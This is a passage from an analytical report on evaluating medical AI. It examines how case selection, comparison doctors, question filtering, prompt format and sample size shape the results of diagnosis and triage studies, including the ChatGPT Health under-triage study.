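The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is better evidence about hospital work than published puzzles are, because nobody picked the patients for being interesting or rewrote the records for teaching. But the sample is small. At triage, o1 was ahead of the better internist by nine patients, and at admission by two. The 95% margin of error on its triage score is almost 11 points, and its lead was statistically significant only at the first two stages. The two raters gave a list the same score only 54% of the time.

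The 76 cases were chosen at random, but all of them include an admission stage, so people who went home are missing here as well. The sample therefore doesn't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. Leaving these people out may have lowered the scores at triage, because minor injuries are easy to diagnose, or raised them, because a passing pain in the chest or stomach may never get a firm explanation.

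Internists may not be the right comparison group. Emergency nurses and physicians do triage, and an internist normally meets the patient later, on the ward. The results fit this objection, since the internists came closest to o1 at admission, which is part of their job, and were furthest behind at the earlier stages. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the same pattern to the model's strength when there is little information. Both explanations could be true, and giving the same 76 records to emergency physicians would help distinguish them.

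Emergency physicians would not necessarily do better than internists. Their training emphasizes ruling out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours, and they can admit someone safely without naming the exact disease. Internists have more practice at writing long lists of possible diagnoses, which is what the study scored. Brodeur and colleagues concede that decisions in an emergency department are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Choosing emergency physicians would improve the comparison, but listing possible diagnoses would still be only part of their work.

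### Choosing the doctors

A claim that a model beats doctors depends on which cases and which doctors were chosen. The study by McDuff and colleagues shows how much the doctors' working conditions can matter even when the cases and the model stay the same. Internists first worked unaided, then tried again with either search engines and standard reference works or those same resources plus the language model.

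| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Internists, unaided | 33.6% | 25.5 points |
| Internists with search and references | 44.4% | 14.7 points |
| Internists with the language model | 51.7% | 7.4 points |
| Language model alone | 59.1% | – |

The unaided figure is the least useful of the three for predicting what would happen in a hospital, because doctors do look things up. The second and third rows matter most to a hospital that is thinking of giving its doctors a model, and they suggest a gain of about 7 points from adding it to the doctors' usual tools. The last row also shows that the doctors missed some of the model's correct answers when they worked with it.

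Microsoft's figures changed in a similar way. On the *NEJM* cases, MAI-DxO was almost four times as accurate as physicians with no references and a little over twice as accurate as those with textbooks and search. Barring online sources was a reasonable way to keep doctors from finding the published answers, but it also removed help they would have in practice.

Limited time and weaker motivation can lower human scores too. Physicians in the first Microsoft study were told to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor whose own patient has an unexplained and possibly fatal illness will usually read about it, think it over overnight and call a colleague.

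Сизов points out that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases as hard as those in *NEJM*, but neither took part in the comparison. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer only has to refer the patient to an oncologist, not identify the cancer. Nori and colleagues recognize this and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. They argue that no individual could master the full range of the journal's cases.

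Whether the comparison is fair depends on who would otherwise do the work. In a remote clinic with one general practitioner and a six-month wait for specialists, a lone generalist with a search engine is a fair comparison, and the results are encouraging. In a university hospital, the alternative to the model is a team with several specialists, and these studies don't estimate how well such a team would do. A study could include both comparisons at moderate cost, since the cases and scoring are already in place.

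Sometimes the test conditions favour the model regardless of which doctors it is compared with. All of these comparisons used text or a computer screen. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. A doctor who only reads a triage note has to work without this information, which a text-only model could not have used anyway.

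### Dropping the questions that models get right

Some benchmarks select questions that models tend to get wrong. When the leading models all score close to the maximum, a developer can give them a large pool of questions and drop those they answer correctly. MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level exam questions, was built using a filter of this kind, among other steps.

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly lowers scores by construction. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Both get the same 500 right, each gets another 100 right that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 300. If the developer drops every question that A answered correctly, 400 remain. B scores 25% on these and A scores zero, although both scored 60% on the full pool.

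If the developer filters with both models, 300 questions remain and both models score zero. A third model, C, also answers 600 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, including, by chance, 60 of the remaining 300. It scores 20% on the finished benchmark and appears to be a major advance, although all three models were equally accurate on the original questions.

In practice, A will score above zero, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If A gets a question right half the time, the question has an even chance of being kept after a single attempt, and A will then answer about half of these kept questions correctly on the final test. A's score will still be too low compared with B's. Other models from the same developer are probably also at a disadvantage if they have similar training data and make similar mistakes.

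Keeping only the questions that models fail also concentrates errors in the answer key. If 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong key, a model with sound medical knowledge will be marked wrong on all 20, so the filter will keep them all. Their share rises from 2% of the pool to 5% of the 400 questions left after filtering with A, and to almost 7% of the 300 left after filtering with both. Doctors should therefore review the questions again after filtering, when there are fewer to read and a larger share are likely to have a wrong key.

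Despite these problems, filtering is an easy way to find out what the best models still can't do, and it leaves enough room at the top of the scale to tell new models apart. Scores on filtered tests, including the hard subset of HealthBench, do not estimate how much medicine a model knows. Rankings should list the models used for filtering separately or leave them out.

Questions that are hard for people are often easy for models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did nearly as well on the German exam questions that most students had missed as on the whole exam. Cases chosen because they challenge doctors, like *NEJM*'s, will tend to widen a model's lead over doctors, and cases chosen because models fail on them will narrow or reverse that lead. A fair comparison requires choosing cases without regard to how hard doctors or models find them, for example by including every patient who arrives in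 a given week.

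## An emergency error rate based on two scenarios

A test can make a model look worse than it is even if no one filters the questions. If the test contains only two emergencies and the model handles one of them badly, its error rate for emergencies will be high, however well it would have handled others. This happened in the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched as a section of ChatGPT on January 7, 2026.

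*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the reference answer required. The 52% comes from two invented patients, but Mount Sinai, the researchers' hospital, announced it in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) as a failure in "more than half" of the cases that needed emergency care. A researcher quoted in Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* applied it to individual users, saying that someone with respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis had "a 50/50 chance" of hearing that it was no big deal.

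### Sixty vignettes and 960 responses

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to an asthma attack. Each had a version with only symptoms and medical history, and another that added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The team then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by combining four two-way choices:

- The patient was Black or White.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
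- The message did or did not include a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms.
- The patient did or did not face an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance.

Five team members entered the resulting 960 prompts between January 9 and 11, each prompt in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. The instructions in each prompt limited it to the information in the message and required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

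Three physicians who co-wrote the study set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. For half of the scenarios, they accepted two neighbouring letters as correct. Twelve scenarios, including appendicitis and a bleeding stomach, allowed either C or D, and ChatGPT Health gave one of those letters in 99.5% of its responses to them. The headline figure covers only the two scenarios where D was the sole correct answer.

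### Where the 52% comes from

In the first scenario, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is slightly low and the carbon dioxide in their blood has begun to rise, which can be an early sign of respiratory failure. In the second scenario, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is thirsty, urinating a lot and mildly nauseated. This patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

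The study's supplement gives the number of under-triaged responses for each scenario. It also covers four classic emergencies that the team tested later: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
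| **Both** | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| **All six** | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The 52% error rate is the average of 88% for one scenario and 16% for the other, so it isn't close to the rate for either. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Health didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to the hospital, but it told them to go in 27 of 32 responses. All 33 errors across the two scenarios were a C, so ChatGPT Health never told either patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

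The classic emergencies were not in the first version of the paper. According to the journal's peer review file, one reviewer worried that the main claim depended on very few emergency vignettes. The team then tested the four new scenarios on January 27, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for every patient. The reviewer replied that the combined results made the system look better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested.

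### Why neither 52% nor 17% is a rate among users

The pooled figure of 17% is no better than the 52% as an estimate of how often users with an emergency get the wrong advice. Both figures count each diagnosis equally only because each had 32 prompts. The team added the classic emergencies to find out where the failure stopped. If they had added ten such scenarios instead of four, and the model had handled them equally well, the pooled rate would have been 33 of 384, or 9%. The later tests may also have used a different build of the model.

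The emergencies that users bring to a chatbot could be harder or easier than these. As another reviewer noted, people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. This probably removes many obvious cases and leaves people who are unsure, such as an asthma patient who can still talk. In that case, the two original scenarios would resemble users' emergencies more than the classic ones do, and the true rate could be well above 17%. But neither figure includes heart attacks, sepsis or most other emergencies, and ChatGPT Health may handle many of those as well as it handled the stroke.

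A single scenario can't represent all patients with the same diagnosis either. When ChatGPT Health chose C for the asthma patient, it often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It might well have chosen D for someone too breathless to do so. The 88% therefore applies to one attack of a particular severity, and the error rate could be quite different for milder or more severe attacks.

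### How much information 64 responses contain

If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 52% would be about 12 points either way. But they came from two scenarios with 32 responses each. With an intraclass correlation *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect explained earlier is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5, so the responses would carry about as much information as 64 / 16.5 ≈ 3.9 independent ones. The margin of error would be roughly 50 points, which covers almost every possible rate.

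The assumed value of 0.5 is close to what the data suggest. The difference between the two diagnoses accounts for about 52% of the variance in the 64 results, although two scenarios are far too few to estimate *ρ* for emergencies in general. With the same *ρ*, the 192 responses on all six diagnoses would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Twelve new emergencies with one prompt each would have given the team more information about the overall rate than the 64 responses did.

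One reviewer made a similar objection to the total of 960, pointing out that most of the variations hardly affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that these were not 960 independent clinical scenarios.

The variants were still useful for testing whether irrelevant details change the advice. In the scenarios with two acceptable answers, the share of responses that differed from the usual answer rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when family or friends made a reassuring remark. In the scenarios with one correct answer, none of the four variations had a statistically significant effect on under-triage, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out an important effect.

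### The same emergencies in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result depended on the form of the prompt. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one variant of each vignette, in which the patient was a man, no one made a reassuring remark, and he faced no obstacle to care. A physician checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words, and two language models converted free-text answers into letter codes.

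| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but the highest emergency error rate was three times the lowest. With only four vignettes, a change in how the models answer one or two of them is enough to cause a difference that large.

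The 17% in this table represents 8 errors in 48 responses from six models other than ChatGPT Health, all on the asthma vignette without measurements. ChatGPT Health made one error on the same four prompts, or 25%. Its pooled error rate, also 17%, is unrelated to the figure in this table.

Part of the 50% comes from converting the models' prose answers into letters. When the ketoacidosis patient described only symptoms, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't test. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so this advice often became a C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that they collected new responses for each format, so they can't fully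 separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

They also ran a separate experiment with their own asthma case, and the effect went the other way. They gave each model the case 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. When a letter was required, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

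Requiring the models to answer with a letter therefore caused errors on one asthma case but removed errors in the larger replication. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, and the current version withdraws this as a general claim. The effect of the format depends on the case and the model, so no fixed adjustment can correct the original 52% for it.

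The replication also has a selection problem, because it used only one of the 16 variants. In a smaller check with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the ketoacidosis case without measurements. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all eight variants that had no reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight where family or friends played down the symptoms. This weakness could not show up in the main replication, so its 17% may be too favourable to the models.

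### When doctors dispute the reference answer

A physician on the replication team reviewed 24 free-text answers, a sample that deliberately included many difficult ones. In 15 contested cases, the physician's own judgment of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range only six times. The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

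This is the opinion of one doctor, who is also an author of a paper criticising the original study. Asthma guidelines supported the original answer, and the three physicians behind it could also cite the rising carbon dioxide in the version with measurements. But the error rate depends heavily on this one judgement. If C were also acceptable for the asthma patient, 28 of the 33 errors would disappear. The remaining five would give a rate of 16% for ketoacidosis alone and 3% for all six diagnoses.

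Those five errors are better evidence of a dangerous failure than the 28. The laboratory results met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, and in several of its explanations ChatGPT Health named the condition before advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It gave the correct answer on the one variant that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. Testing only that variant would have missed the problem, so running all 16 was worthwhile even though it did little to make the overall rate more precise.

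### OpenAI's reply and the case for a stress test

OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a member of the company's health team, who noted that the errors came from two scenarios and that about 85% came from one. The study's supplement confirms both points. OpenAI also re-ran the evaluation with follow-up questions allowed, and the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

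Asking is often the right first step. A doctor on the phone would want to know the asthma patient's latest peak-flow reading and whether the inhaler still helped. But the 80% figure counts questions, and a question helps only if the patient answers it and then gets the right advice. A better test would supply scripted answers and score the final recommendation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field. Trials with real users, discussed in the next section, go further.

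Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that the study was a stress test, which looks for failures under chosen conditions. They argued that the tool is available free at all hours and does not turn away people with emergencies, and that OpenAI's HealthBench includes emergency referrals. When millions of people use a system, even a rare error can kill someone. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew that developers need to know where such tools fail before they can build safeguards.

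This is a good defence of the study, but not of the 52% as a rate. One clear case is enough to show that ChatGPT Health can give dangerous advice to someone with ketoacidosis. Estimating how often it gives dangerous advice in emergencies would require a representative sample of the emergencies that users bring to it.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 1,000 of them has an emergency, under-triage of 1% would affect 2,300 people a week, and under-triage of 50% would affect 115,000. OpenAI should fix the fault in either case, but whether the chatbot leaves people with emergencies better or worse off depends on the rate and on what they would have done without it.

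The study's tests of suicidal thoughts show that its approach can reveal a failure without explaining it. For one patient who had thought of a method, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 with normal laboratory results. The patient was in the same danger in both sets, so this was a real failure. It also suggested that laboratory results suppressed the banner. The team then wrote five more scenarios, and in one of them the banner appeared more often *with* the results. Across all seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, only 4 of the 14 vignettes produced the banner in any variant. These results confirmed that the banner was unreliable but did not support the explanation that laboratory results suppressed it.

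Ramaswamy and colleagues went beyond the stress-test argument when they wrote that their error rates "likely constitute a lower bound on real-world performance". They reasoned that real messages are less complete than their vignettes, so the system would probably do no better with them. Their data give limited support for this. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient five times when it had the measurements and never when it had only the symptoms. For patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended unnecessary care in 34% of responses with measurements and 95% without, so less information made it more cautious there. Even if incomplete messages raised the error rate for every diagnosis, the overall rate could still be far below 52% if cases like the asthma one made up a smaller share of users' emergencies.

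The result also describes an outdated version of the product. According to the study log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that by July 2026 free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Running the 64 original prompts on each new model would be an easy way to check whether this fault remains.

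### A larger test of psychiatric emergencies

A test with more scenarios can produce a more stable error rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 mental health vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The vignettes combined an illness with a risk, such as psychosis with a danger to others or an eating disorder with failing physical health. A language model wrote them and a psychiatrist checked them.

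The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. In all 23, they recommended seeking help within 24–48 hours, as in the ChatGPT Health study. If the trials had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 3% to 8%. Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for related vignettes and repeated use of the same chatbots, and got an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. That is wide for 415 trials, but far narrower than an interval based on two scenarios could be.

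The format also mattered less. When the team asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of one of the four categories, the chatbots recognized slightly more of the emergencies, 96.2% compared with 94.4%.

Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time, so some apparent errors at the less urgent levels may reflect disagreement among professionals. The under-triage rate was 8.1% among vignettes that at least 75% of raters considered emergencies. The range of 5.5% to 8.1% is small compared with the effect of changing one asthma answer in the ChatGPT Health study.

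The chatbots missed few emergencies, but they recommended overly urgent care for 54% of routine cases and 80% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have an under-triage rate of zero, so that rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

The 5.5% is not an error rate among users either, because two psychiatrists chose the types of case, a quarter of the vignettes were emergencies by design, and the typical message was a complete account of more than 500 words. Three of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The lower figure doesn't show that chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies better than physical ones, because the two studies tested different systems with different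 instructions. A fair comparison would test the same chatbots on a few dozen emergencies of each kind, with the same prompt and with independent doctors deciding the correct answers.

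## From complete written cases to patients and medical records

By the time a model reads a vignette, someone has done much of the clinical work. They have taken the history, examined the patient, run the tests, left out most of what turned out not to matter, and decided what the question is.

In use, a model may itself have to question a patient, search a medical record, make several decisions in a row, or advise someone who won't follow the advice. These demands usually add to the difficulty effect, but they can also make a case easier, since a model that can ask questions may obtain a fact the vignette left out.

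### Several decisions about one patient

Benchmarks usually score each question separately, but a patient needs the whole plan to be right. If a model makes each of five decisions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for about 59% of patients (0.9⁵). It would need about 98% accuracy on each decision to get all five right for 90% of patients. If the errors are not independent, the share of patients with no errors at 90% accuracy could range from 50%, if no patient had more than one error, to 90%, if the errors always fell on the same patients.

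In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) scored models both ways. They used 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions about the same patient, and counted a case as correct only if the model answered every question correctly. They also calculated how many cases each model would get right if its errors were independent.

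| Model | Questions correct | Cases fully correct | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The last column shows that multiplication accounts for nearly all of the drop in scores on complete cases, though Cha and colleagues interpret it as a decline in performance. They also asked every question in a new conversation, so no model had to continue from its own earlier answer.

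The same arithmetic explains why small models seemed to lose more. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 answered 74.4% of questions correctly. With an average of 2.5 questions per case, it would get about 48% of cases fully correct if its errors were independent, and the actual figure was 48.1%.

Counting by patient is still useful because it shows how many patients can be affected by errors even when a model answers 90% of questions correctly. But it's a strict measure, since one harmless error fails the whole case. Errors in a real sequence would probably not be independent either. A wrong diagnosis tends to lead to the wrong treatment, which concentrates errors in fewer patients, while an unexpected test result can reveal an early mistake in time to correct it.

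### Before the test results arrive

Most exam cases give the important results before the question. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, one stage at a time. The models first had to select the diseases worth considering, then the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. They received the next findings even if they had done badly on the previous stage.

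Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement of the study, reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

The second figure looks worse than it is because the questions had several correct options, and the team counted an answer as a failure unless it included all of them and nothing else. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time would get a whole list of 15 right only 21% of the time. When Rao and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the models scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is a substantial weakness, but the models evidently got much of each list right.

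The team also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores. No doctors took the test, so it's unclear how many would have selected exactly the diseases in the answer key. Experts are more likely to disagree about which diseases to consider early on than about a confirmed diagnosis.

The study's main measure, PrIME-LLM, combines five accuracies: differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, treatment and other questions. Rao and colleagues plot them on five equally spaced axes, join the points, and divide the area by that of a perfect model. With accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅ in order around the plot, the score is

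(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁)/5.

A model with 90% accuracy on every axis gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.81, so the measure roughly squares accuracy. This largely explains why the models' scores range from 0.64 to 0.78 on PrIME-LLM but only from 0.81 to 0.90 on ordinary accuracy. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

Rao and colleagues intended the area to reward balanced performance, but it doesn't always do so. A model with 80% accuracy on every axis scores 0.64, while a model with 100% on three neighbouring axes and 50% on the other two has the same average accuracy but scores 0.65. If the two weak axes were not next to each other, the uneven model would score 0.60. The five separate accuracies are more informative than the combined score.

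Asking the same question at early and late stages makes the comparison fairer. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* did this with 104 difficult cases and older models. Claude 3 Opus named the correct main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases from the history and physical examination, and in 54.5% with basic laboratory and imaging results added. A benchmark that always supplies those results would have given only the higher figure.

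### Asking the patient

Even the early stages of a teaching case give the model the patient's history without its having to ask. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) measured how much of the history models can obtain by asking. They turned 4,041 records of emergency visits into simulated triage conversations. The tested model started with the patient's age, vital signs and some past illnesses. Another model played the patient and was given further facts from the record, such as the main complaint, the level of pain and the medication taken at home. A program checked each answer against the record.

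After two questions, all the models had drawn out about 19% of the facts the patient could report, and after six they had drawn out about 53%. Differences appeared only later, and by the tenth and last question the share ranged from 58% to 68%, with GPT-5.6 at 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 63.9%. The models found out less about medical history and medication, where the range was 43% to 57%.

Gathering a low share of the facts isn't necessarily a fault, because triage has to be quick and a nurse assessing a twisted ankle doesn't need the full list of the patient's tablets. In the dataset of conversations that Zhu and colleagues released, ten rounds covered 66% of all the facts but 86% of those marked as important for triage. The study has no figure for human nurses, but it does show that a model that asks its own questions will often decide without facts that a vignette would have provided.

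In a second experiment, every model read the same finished conversation and rated the patient's urgency on the five-level scale the hospital had used. Claude Fable 5's ratings agreed most closely with the recorded levels, although GPT-5.6 had been slightly better at obtaining facts. A test with complete cases would measure only how well a model uses facts, so it could favour a model that is poor at obtaining them.

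Claude Fable 5 rated 41.3% of patients as less urgent than the hospital had, and GPT-5.6 rated 37.3% as less urgent. These figures cover all patients and include differences of a single level, so they aren't comparable with the 52% from the ChatGPT Health study, which covered only emergencies. The recorded levels also contain errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the definition of a wrong triage level, though only 3.3% were under-triaged.

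### Searching a hospital record

Hospital doctors also have to decide which examinations and tests to request. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this task, using the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). In one version, the models received all the relevant information at once, while in the other they received only the patient's history and had to request the rest.

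Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% when it was given all the information to 45.5% when it had to request the information. The two other models in this comparison lost 13 and 11 percentage points. Both versions covered the same diseases, so the drops are a fairly direct estimate of how much accuracy these models lost by having to gather the information. They are weak evidence about current models. Llama 2 Chat recognized only 26.5% of abnormally low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range printed beside them. Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because of rules on the use of the patient data.

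Two years later, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with records from the same database. Its system, MIRA, uses GPT-4o and plans its steps with o1-preview. Like MAI-DxO, MIRA starts with little information and has to ask for more. It talks to a simulated patient, requests examinations, tests and scans, prescribes drugs and can book an operation.

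MIRA made the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. Four board-certified physicians worked on 311 of these cases through a similar interface. They diagnosed 78.1% correctly, compared with 87.8% for MIRA on the same subset. A second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, diagnosed 71.1% correctly.

All 574 patients had one of eight diagnoses: the four abdominal diseases, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung or pancreatic cancer. This is a narrow set for an emergency department, which also sees heart attacks, strokes, broken bones and people with nothing seriously wrong. Appendicitis makes up 148 of the cases, and MIRA missed only two of them. It did worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infection (77.6%), which Ferber and colleagues describe as frequent reasons for emergency visits. MIRA would probably have scored lower if the eight diseases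 had appeared in the proportions that a typical emergency department sees.

The team also kept only patients whose diagnosis on admission matched the one at discharge, because they used only information from the first 24 hours and wanted the diagnosis to be possible within that time. But this rule removes patients whose doctors first suspected the wrong disease. Those patients might benefit most from a second opinion, and their cases might also mislead a model.

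The simulated patient answered from the history in the discharge summary, which a doctor had written at the end of the hospital stay, so it wasn't an independent source of facts either. MIRA had to ask for the information, but someone had already decided which parts of the patient's story to record. Ferber and colleagues point out that the doctors compared with MIRA talked to the same simulated patient. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make 88.9% a good estimate for real conversations.

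The interface put the doctors at a disadvantage because it had no ready-made sets of blood tests. They had to tick each substance separately, whereas a hospital system usually lets them order a standard set at once. They requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with MIRA's 51.1%, and may have missed some diagnoses as a result. The board-certified physicians may also have had an advantage, because each worked through about 78 cases and could have noticed that the same few diseases kept coming up, while MIRA started each case afresh.

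Ferber and colleagues ran a smaller test on 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The hospital had admitted 38 of them and sent the other 42 home. MIRA admitted all 38, along with 9 of the 42. The main test could not have revealed this caution, because the hospital had admitted everyone in it.

All these records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as do those in ELICITED and the 76 emergency patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. Four studies therefore reflect one hospital's patients and the way its staff order tests and write notes. Repeating one of them with records from a district hospital in another country would probably be more informative than a fifth study from Boston.

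### Advising members of the public

In the studies so far, the model's answer was the final result, but when a model advises a member of the public, that person decides what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to consult one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

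The models did very well at naming conditions when they received the scenarios directly. Much of that accuracy disappeared when people used them.

| | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first and last rows differ by more than 60 points. About 26 of those points were lost because the right condition never came up in the conversation, and at least 34 because participants didn't include it in their answers.

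Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

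Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. A model typically mentioned about two conditions, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The 60-point gap applies only to naming conditions. In choosing a course of action, which matters more for safety, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and people using them less than 44.2%, a gap of about 12 points. For Llama 3, this difference was not statistically significant. Participants with a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

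The scoring may also explain part of the larger gap. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more when tested alone.

The trial has the same weakness as the ChatGPT Health study, though to a lesser degree: it has many participants but only ten scenarios, all about common conditions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on how clearly a model presents its advice and whether the user trusts it. Bean and colleagues already have the scenarios and the answer key, so they could repeat the trial with current models fairly easily.

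Real patients could also do better or worse than the participants, who received £2.25 and weren't ill. A person with chest pain has a stronger reason to answer carefully, but may be frightened. The participants could read a complete account of their symptoms, an advantage that patients don't have.

Bean and colleagues also tried using another model as the participant, since this would be much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real ones. Their choices were also unrealistically uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none. They named the right condition in different scenarios than people did.

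This result is a reason for caution about ELICITED and MIRA, which also used simulated patients. Those patients had an easier role, since they only answered questions from a record and didn't have to judge the advice. But they could still be clearer and more cooperative than real people, and checking their answers against the record can't detect that.

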